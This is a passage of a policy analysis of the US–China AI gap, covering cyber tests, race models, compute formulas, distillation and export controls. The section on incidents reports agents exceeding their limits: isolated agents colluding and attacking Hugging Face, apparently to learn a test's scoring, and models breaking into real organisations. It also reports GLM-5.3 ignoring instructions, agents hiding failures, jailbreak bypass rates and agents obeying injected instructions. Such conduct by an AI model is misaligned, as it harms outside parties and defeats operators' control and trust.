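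The US government estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's longer estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is based on Epoch AI's cyber index. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the company's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate set. The two sets were not identical, so the scores show only that a substantial gap remained.

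A model like GLM-5.3 would mainly help a major state's skilled hackers work faster and on a larger scale, while it would give a criminal group without such people abilities it never had. The cyber danger from China's position as a close follower therefore comes at least as much from its companies publishing model weights as from anything its government might do with them. A state in the third group, such as one with a small cyber force and a hostile neighbour, falls between the major state and the criminal group, and it can download GLM-5.3 as easily as the criminals can.

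### Harm from small models

Some harmful uses of AI need very little computing power. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It then broke past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and faked images into steps, and measured the computing power that a model with fewer than 30 billion weights would need to repeat them. Ten Nvidia V100s, an old type of chip that export controls do not cover, would provide more than the upper estimate for every campaign.

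The study measured computing requirements and did not run the campaigns. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough to carry them out, and that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The harms are also far less severe than mass casualties. The study does establish that a limit on compute low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much ordinary work. Transcribing calls for a customer service centre and predicting protein structures, for example, needed more computing than any of the campaigns. An agreement between rival states can therefore reasonably leave these harms to the police and concentrate on dangers that need large models.

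### The thin evidence on biology

No comparable measurements exist for biological weapons, and AISI says the cyber results support no conclusion about other capabilities. There also appears to be no published laboratory trial comparing novices who used a 2026 model, from either the leader or a follower, with a control group who worked without one.

Such a trial would matter because correct answers to written questions don't reliably predict success in the laboratory, where people also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Without a trial, an analyst can give only conditional answers. If a closed American model has crossed a biological threshold, a Chinese open-weight model with the same score on relevant tests should count as dangerous until someone shows otherwise. The general gap of six or seven months is a weak starting point for estimating when such a model will appear, since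 the cyber gap alone has ranged from four to ten months.

### Whether followers take more risk

The evidence so far concerns what followers can do. Many people also expect followers to be less careful, because they have to cut corners to catch up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman examined this reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) with a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

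Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The enmity *e* is 0 if a team is just as happy for a rival to win, and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

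Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower will therefore try to overtake if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ / e

A leader that wants to stay in front can choose a safety level of at most Δ / e, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is enmity. If Δ is at least as large as e, it can choose complete safety. If the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.4 instead, the leader can choose 0.75, and the chance falls to 25%. If enmity is 1 but the follower's capability is only 0.3, the chance of disaster is 50%.

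Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that more information can make the race more dangerous. The next table shows this for the same two teams under total enmity, assuming that each capability was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Leader's safety level | Follower's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, even their own | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
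| Only their own capability | 0.4 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |

The leader wins in every row, so any disaster comes from the leader's AI. This is true even in the lower two rows, where the follower takes more risk than the leader, as the common view predicts. The follower adds to the danger by being close, because the leader is then more likely to lose its lead if it is cautious.

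Whether that result applies to real states depends on the danger. The model counts only the winner's AI, which suits a race that ends permanently once someone wins. With a threshold danger, the loser may later build the same system, so the loser's low safety level matters too. The model also treats capability as fixed and lets each team choose only once, whereas real developers can change course when they see an accident coming or see a rival have one.

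Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models the trade-off between states in international races to develop risky technologies. States might well have higher enmity than companies, because a company that loses a race can sell something else, while a government may fear for its security. Under the formula above, enmity matters a great deal for a state far behind. When Δ is 0.5, the follower prefers to let the leader win safely if its enmity, e, is 0.4, but prefers almost any gamble to losing if e is 1. An analyst judging whether a distant follower will be reckless should therefore look first at its relations with the leader and then at its chips.

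### Safeguards and rules in China

Tests of Chinese models give some support to the view that followers are less careful. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. With a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that a third party had inserted into their work. These differences are too large to attribute to the tone of the press release that announced them, which praises American dominance at length.

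In more recent tests, safeguards were also weak. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against the protected Claude models. CAISI was less critical of GLM-5.2's safeguards and security, calling them "mixed".

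These results reflect both how much effort the developer put into safeguards and its decision to publish the weights, which weakens any safeguards. An analyst should separate the two. Publishing appeals to followers because they can win users that way without having the best model. But it is a business choice, and a follower that kept its weights closed could protect its model as well as the leader does.

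There are also signs of growing caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, which gave it two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. They also quote the view that Chinese management of open-weight risks is becoming more sophisticated. Z.ai's delay was short compared with the months for which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and its safeguards turned out to be weak, but the decision to wait suggests that it was not indifferent to the danger.

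Chinese law imposes duties on AI developers, but mostly for purposes other than preventing catastrophes. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, companies whose public services could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures focus heavily on prohibited content, and they exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and AI help with biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance with no penalties. A Chinese laboratory could therefore comply with the rules on public services and still test a dangerous agent internally with little outside scrutiny.

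### The incidents at American laboratories

The most serious known failures of control in 2026 happened at the leader's laboratories. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was larger than the first reports suggested. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring system worked. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face fought off the agents with considerable effort, using open-weight models. Open weights make Chinese models risky, but they also allowed Hugging Face to run the models it used for defence on its own machines.

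At the end of July Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. Anadolu Agency reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had configured wrongly. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Both companies have reputations for care, large safety teams and strong reasons to avoid such embarrassment, but these did not prevent the incidents.

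Chinese AI agents have misbehaved on a smaller scale. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Irregular's tests the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. In September Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. But The Straits Times notes that there was no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control on their own, as agents at American companies had.

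One explanation is that the leader's models were the first able to break out, in which case followers should expect similar incidents some months later. Another is that Chinese laboratories have had incidents and not disclosed them. The public record isn't enough to tell which is right. Either way, the incidents are evidence that recklessness isn't limited to followers, and they fit the race model's result that the leading team can cause a disaster. Later incidents may be harder to stop. OpenAI could stop its agents because it ran them on its own computers, but nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model with the same abilities.

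## Converting a shortage of computing power into months of delay

American developers have many times more computing power than their Chinese rivals, yet their best public models are only six or seven months ahead on tests. A short formula for converting a chip shortage into months of delay gives roughly twice that gap, so either the inputs are wrong or Chinese developers have ways of making up for the shortage.

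### When both sides keep growing

Suppose the leader and the follower have equally good methods, and the effective compute of each grows by a factor g every year. The follower always has R times less than the leader. If the leader has effective compute E today, the follower will have E × gᵗ / R after t years. It reaches E when gᵗ equals R, so

delay in years = ln R / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Both sides grow at the same rate here, so the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal.

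The delay grows with the logarithm of R, so even a huge shortage causes a fairly modest delay. If g is 13, each doubling of R adds just over three months, whether R goes from 2 to 4 or from 16 to 32.

The best-known estimate for China comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. As ChinaTalk reports it, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP looked at how capabilities have risen with compute in the past and concluded that this advantage alone should be worth a lead of about 13 months. The formula gives the same delay if

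ln 16 / ln g = 13/12, so ln g = 2.77 / 1.083 = 2.56, and g ≈ 13

Effective compute would therefore have to grow about 13-fold a year. Part of that growth comes from more and better chips, and part from better methods. If compute grows by a factor c each year and methods improve by a factor a, effective compute grows by a factor g = c × a.

Epoch AI's figures for the two parts give a similar answer. It estimates that compute for frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year and that methods improve threefold or sixfold a year. With a threefold gain, g is 15 and a 16-fold shortage causes a 12-month delay. With a sixfold gain, g is 30 and the delay is 10 months. The delay is not very sensitive to g, since doubling the gain in methods shortens it by only about two and a half months.

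### Which compute to count

Estimates of R vary much more. The IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts the American advantage at about ten times, not 16. According to Just Security, the Federal Reserve estimated in October 2025 that the United States controlled 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, which is a ratio of just over five.

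These figures measure different things. A national share includes chips that serve customers or belong to companies with no frontier model. ChinaTalk uses the 16-fold figure to compare top laboratories, while 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the compute in a single project matters most. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced chips and China had 15%, but that even Google had about 15%. If China put 10% of the world's advanced chips into one national project, and the leading American company had 15% to 20%, R would be at most two.

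The table shows the delay for each ratio when g is 13.

| What the ratio compares | R | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese national project and the largest US company (AI Futures Project's scenario) | 1.5 to 2 | 2 to 3 months |
| National shares of high-end compute (Federal Reserve, in Just Security) | 5.3 | 8 months |
| US and Chinese AI compute (Fist and colleagues) | 10 | 11 months |
| Top laboratories, including rented compute (IFP, in ChinaTalk) | 16 | 13 months |
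| Yearly production of AI computing power (Fist and colleagues) | 50 to 100 | 18 to 22 months |

The last row would apply only if China had to rely on chips from its own factories. If R is about five, as in the second row, the formula gives a delay of eight months. That is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI has observed since 2023, so copying would explain very little of China's progress.

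A laboratory's own compute is a better predictor of when it will train a certain model than its country's total, because a bank's chips don't train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two small developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Zhipu's GLM models were only a few months behind on cyber tests. A compute ratio between 10 and 16 is therefore reasonable for the leading Chinese laboratories, but it would change quickly if the government decided to pool the country's chips.

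### When the follower's compute stops growing

Now suppose that the follower keeps the chips it has but gets no more. Its effective compute grows only through better methods, so the time it needs to reach today's frontier is

delay in years = ln R / ln a

But the leader keeps adding chips, so the wait is longer for capabilities that nobody has yet. If the leader's compute grows fivefold in the next year, a 16-fold shortage becomes an 80-fold one. The table's third column gives the wait for a capability the leader reaches a year after the freeze, counted from the day the leader reaches it. The last column is for a state with a thousandth of the leader's compute.

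| Yearly gain in methods (a) | R = 16, today's frontier | R = 16, frontier in a year | R = 1,000, today's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 years | 4.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.5 years | 2.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 | 8 months | 13 months | 1.7 years |

Whether denying chips to a rival delays it long enough therefore depends on which capability is feared. A freeze may delay the follower by a year or two if a model with that capability already exists, but the delay is longer if the capability is still some way off. The last column also assumes that the state trains its own model, although it would probably download one instead.

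Controls usually slow the growth of a follower's compute and are unlikely to freeze it completely. If its compute still doubled each year while methods improved threefold a year, its effective compute would grow sixfold annually, and a 16-fold shortage would delay it by 1.5 years. The delay would fall from that in the first row of the table to that in the second.

### Why estimates of progress in methods differ

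The rate at which methods improve hardly affects the delay while both sides are adding chips, but under a freeze the delay ranges from eight months to two and a half years depending on that rate. The highest of the three rates comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, who estimated that "catch-up" progress might be about 60-fold a year.

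Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier, where developers have to discover what works. A follower knows that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. The follower can also train on the leader's outputs, and the compute used to produce the leader's model doesn't count toward the follower's total.

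The estimate also depends on which test is used. A study of how well models predict text will miss most improvements in post-training, while one based on benchmark scores will include them, along with any training aimed at the benchmarks. Epoch AI compared models that had learned from DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, with models that had not. Those that had learned from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute for the same score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. An estimate based mainly on mathematics would therefore greatly overstate the pace of progress in general use.

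The observed gap offers a rough check on these rates. If R is 16 and the follower is seven months behind, g must be about 116. With compute growing fivefold a year, methods would have to improve about 23-fold a year, well above Epoch's figures and well below 60. But a rate estimated from how quickly followers have caught up already includes the benefits of copying, so deducting months for copying would count those benefits twice. If methods improve 60-fold a year (a = 60) and compute still grows fivefold, the basic formula gives a delay of just under six months. Deducting six and a half months for distillation would then imply that the follower arrives before the leader.

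For the same reason, the eight-month figure for a frozen follower holds only while the follower can copy a leader. If the leader kept its models and methods secret, 60 would be far too high.

### Whether better methods need chips

A freeze could also slow progress in methods, because researchers use chips to test ideas. Epoch AI finds that AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments. The value of some methods only becomes clear at large scale. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a follower limited to smaller runs benefits less from the same design.

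More researchers would not easily make up for missing chips. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI multiplied the pool of research talent a thousandfold, with every addition as good as the best human researchers, and estimated that progress would be only 25 times faster. That estimate depends on many assumptions. The group also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

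A counterargument is that scarcity makes developers inventive. Brookings says efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese laboratories than at American ones, largely out of necessity. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking stores its weights in a compact four-bit format that makes it cheaper to run, and DeepSeek has developed widely admired ways of saving memory and training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its speculative estimate for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 followed, is ten times higher.

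Epoch AI doubts that developers with few chips find new methods faster than those with many. Larger laboratories can run more experiments and pay more for staff, and they invented both Transformer-based language models and reasoning models. They can also adopt whatever their poorer rivals publish, and an efficiency gain that both sides use leaves the larger laboratories with the same proportional advantage.

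A follower with frozen compute and little access to the leader's work would probably improve its methods more slowly than the leader does now. If the efficiency of its methods only doubled each year, it would take four years to overcome a 16-fold shortage. If it could still read papers, hire people from abroad and query the leader's models, a delay of one to two years seems more likely. No state at China's level has been through a complete freeze, so there is no direct evidence for either figure.

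### How distillation shortens the wait

The usual explanation for the gap between a calculated 13 months and an observed six or seven is distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes four ways in which a developer can use a stronger model to train its own:

- It can have the teacher write problems and worked solutions, which become training data.
- It can collect the teacher's step-by-step reasoning and train the student to imitate it.
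- It can use the teacher to remove errors and junk from data it already has.
- It can have the teacher grade the student's attempts at tasks that are hard to check, such as translating a large program into another language.

Copying saves a follower the most where the leader's training takes the most compute. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that succeed. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The leader spends compute on all the failed attempts, while a follower can collect just the successful ones. Because the leader's chips generate them, the follower's chips are free for other work.

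Small experiments show that a model can improve by training on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from R1, its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, Hindustan Times reports. A smaller model can learn less this way. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a model with 32 billion weights trained on its output scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

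A follower can't copy a whole model through distillation. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training, but the developer still has to do the rest. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with the student's earlier training and don't always improve the student. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told his AI staff that copying Claude would at best keep narrowing the gap and could hardly take them past Claude. He banned them from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

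### The scale of copying

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Toner counts more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the worked examples used to train R1 contained about 6.4 billion.

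In September Anthropic attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese companies. Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges, mostly on software engineering and long tasks. The total is about 11 times the one Anthropic reported in February, but some of the increase may reflect better detection.

All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw the practice. Outsiders can't inspect its logs. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, but they have the same commercial interest. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

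Chinese sources provide some evidence of distillation from American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, likewise describes Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on extracting step-by-step reasoning. These records make the accusations hard to dismiss as invention. But the documents Reuters reviewed mostly concern smaller models for particular uses, so they reveal little about how much the best Chinese models gained from distilling Claude or ChatGPT.

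Whether a follower had permission to distil a model does not affect the estimate of delay, but the legitimacy of distillation is disputed. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that it was a standard technique, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the same point. American companies do routinely distil their own models.

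### How many months distillation is worth

ChinaTalk reports that IFP estimated distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. Halving the delay in the formula means replacing R with its square root. The follower would then be delayed as if it had four times less compute instead of 16 times less, so distillation would have to make its compute four times as effective.

That is plausible. Epoch AI weakly concluded that distillation could make training several times more efficient across a broad range of skills, though probably not ten times. In one of its cases, Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so it contributed at most a sixfold gain in that case. With g at 13, a sixfold gain would be equal to a little over eight months. However, IFP and Epoch AI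 both relied on the R1 experiments, so they are not fully independent.

Other estimates also come from fewer independent sources than it seems. Fist and colleagues write that preventing distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, but they attribute the figure to the American AI industry. Saif Khan, a co-author of the report, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Anthropic claims that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, but Anthropic would profit from such a lead, so its claim adds little support.

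Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up. Sokhansanj, a sceptic of new restrictions, wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they act. CNAS favours strong measures but concedes that nobody can measure the effect directly. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

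Chinese models do better in coding and science than on abstract puzzles. This could be because distillation copied the skills that are easiest to extract, or because developers concentrated on skills that sell, so the test scores don't settle the matter either. A fair range for distillation's contribution is three to eight months, based on a two- to sixfold efficiency gain. The 6.5-month figure falls well within that range but is too precise for the evidence.

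### Defences against distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to hide their models' full reasoning, flag suspicious requests and check reasoning that users send back to the model. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses on suspicion of distillation. It says the new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers who try to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

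These figures come from the companies themselves and measure how much data was collected, not how much progress was prevented. A cut of 90% to 99% in September's 180 million messages would leave between 1.8 million and 18 million. In February, Anthropic considered 16 million messages serious enough to make a public accusation. The remaining messages may be less useful because they contain less of the model's reasoning, but a follower could choose its questions more carefully.

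ChinaTalk sees a larger weakness in coding. When a model edits files and runs tests, its actions have to be visible to the customer, even if its reasoning is hidden. A follower can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it. Cyberattacks and AI research both depend heavily on code, so the defences may work least well for some of the most dangerous skills. Resellers abroad still offer access to American models, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

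Even perfect defences would widen the gap slowly. Chinese developers would keep what their models have already learned, and could distil one another's models. If the best Chinese model stopped improving, its backward-looking gap would grow by one month each month, so a gap of six and a half months would take at least another six and a half months to double. Anthropic described its strengthened defences in October 2026, so test results from the end of that year are too early to show their full effect.

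The defences may also cost Anthropic about 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. A leading company might accept that loss for a few months' advantage, but it could reconsider if customers left for a rival with fewer checks.

### Methods, data and stolen models

Followers also learn training methods from the leader. The basic formula already assumes that both sides have the same methods, so China learning of a better one mostly makes that assumption true and doesn't by itself shorten the calculated delay. The follower gains extra only by skipping the leader's failed experiments. If this halved the compute it needed, it would save about three months when g is 13.

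New methods spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. But a follower that learns of a method on the day of release may still need three months for a new training run. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still do most of the search for working methods themselves, even with the leader's work to draw on.

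A follower can save money by buying training data late. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example, it pays a tenth of the price. The savings help most if the follower can spend them on more chips or staff, and much less if nobody will sell it chips. ChinaTalk suspects that these advantages, on top of distillation, are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, and it puts China 13 to 14 months behind without any of them. Its estimate for the extras is based on judgment rather than measurement.

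A follower could eliminate the delay by stealing a frontier model. The weights fit into a file of several terabytes, which Toner says a thief could copy, though not easily. The follower would still lack the leader's chips, so its next model would depend on its own resources. But it could distil the stolen model without limits, and no safeguard at an American company would detect this.

None of the actual thefts Toner cites involved the weights of a frontier model. An intruder took information about OpenAI's methods in 2023, a court convicted a Google employee in January 2026 of stealing files that included chip designs, and hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. An analyst should treat theft of weights as a separate scenario and not average it into the usual delay.

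### When the formulas stop working

AI that speeds up AI research would break the assumption that both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate. Suppose the leader's begins to grow 100-fold a year because AI does much of its research, while the follower's still grows 13-fold. If R is 16 at the start, the follower would need about 22 more months, rather than 13, to match a capability the leader reached after one year, and the delay would keep growing.

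It is unclear how likely this is. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the effect of AI on research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Fist and colleagues think full automation might only keep progress on its present course, because compute would still limit research. A follower could also automate its research, and MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. A follower would have a better chance of keeping up if it had enough chips to run many automated researchers at once.

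Faster research matters even if the delay stays the same. When progress is rapid, a six-month lead that once covered one dangerous new capability may cover several, so defenders would have much more to do in the same time.

The formulas also treat progress as smooth, but a breakthrough can give one developer a sudden lead until others work out how to copy it, and a single release can greatly change a follower's position. A delay of 13 months is an average over many models, so it should not be used to predict when a particular one will be released.

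For specialised models that need little compute, such as biological design tools, R may be irrelevant. The formulas also cover only training, so they don't measure how widely a follower could use its model. A government that reached the danger threshold after 13 months, with a sixteenth of the leader's chips, could run far fewer copies than the leader. That would limit a cyber campaign that needed thousands of agents at once, but might make no difference to a weapons laboratory that needed only a few.

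## Restricting a rival's chips: the record of US controls on China

The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. If a shortage of compute delays capability, four years of controls should have had some effect. That effect is hard to measure because the rules changed almost every year and a great deal of American computing power still reached Chinese developers.

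### What each rule stopped and what it let through

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. It wanted to restrict China's ability to build advanced weapons and commit human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). The rules required exporters to get a licence to send China the fastest AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, or the equipment to make advanced chips. The limit depended partly on how quickly a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China versions with slower connections.

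BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, it replaced the connection-speed test with one based on "performance density", a chip's processing power relative to its size, and extended the licensing rules to 43 countries to catch resale. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that met the new limits.

The 2023 rule also covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule left unclear whether this included renting chips. Chinese companies went on to rent them on a large scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an early 2025 discussion of the controls, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts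 of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for Chinese companies.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need, and on more chipmaking equipment (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). Chinese companies could still buy the H20. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country except close allies. The Trump administration suspended it in May 2025.

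The new administration then blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. But in August Beijing warned Chinese companies against the chip over security and quality concerns, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

Something similar happened with the H200, a stronger chip but still two generations behind Nvidia's best. President Trump agreed to its sale to China in December 2025, and BIS began to consider applications case by case in January. Exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, and each chip faced a 25% tariff on its way through the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But Beijing limited imports to promote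 Chinese processors, and in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 finally restricted Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad. Its licensing threshold for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies is equivalent to 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, according to National Law Review. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Some operators that already had Chinese customers can keep serving them without permission until 17 February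 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The threshold still allows a substantial training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 758 H100s would need about five months for the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's R1, but more than three years for a run of 3 × 10²⁵. A cluster of that size is of little use to a Chinese laboratory near the frontier. But the rule also applies to companies from Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under American arms embargoes. For a developer far behind the frontier, 758 chips could be very useful, if other sanctions did not stop it from renting them.

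### The computing power that still reached China

80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, a type normally used for gaming and design, to run AI. Figures for smuggling come mainly from criminal cases. Prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and another network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. The total could be much higher, since these are only the cases investigators found.

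Renting is the largest channel. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, would come to less than $10 billion a year. The forecast is one indication of how much is rented, though it probably overstates the amount by including some chips for customers with no link to China. Nvidia replied that its revenue would not suffer because other buyers were waiting.

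Enforcement has sometimes sharply reduced these leaks, which critics often cite as proof that the controls are futile. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere. Within weeks of the November rule, Tom's Hardware reported that data centres in Asia had spare capacity.

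China's own factories could not make up for a complete loss of American chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Memory is a particular problem, since only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

Each of Huawei's chips is also weaker than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion operations a second in a four-bit format, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 50 quadrillion when it runs a model. The gap in memory speed is smaller, at about five to one. Huawei can partly compensate by linking more chips. Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* reports that in 2025 Huawei showed a system of 384 chips that beat an Nvidia system of 72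 on some measures. Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips, which is difficult for a company that can't get enough memory.

Training on Huawei chips has also proved difficult. DeepSeek failed to train a model on them in 2025 and delayed the model's release. According to American officials and media reports, DeepSeek trained a later model on American chips that the controls bar from sale to China. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether Huawei systems can work reliably through long training runs.

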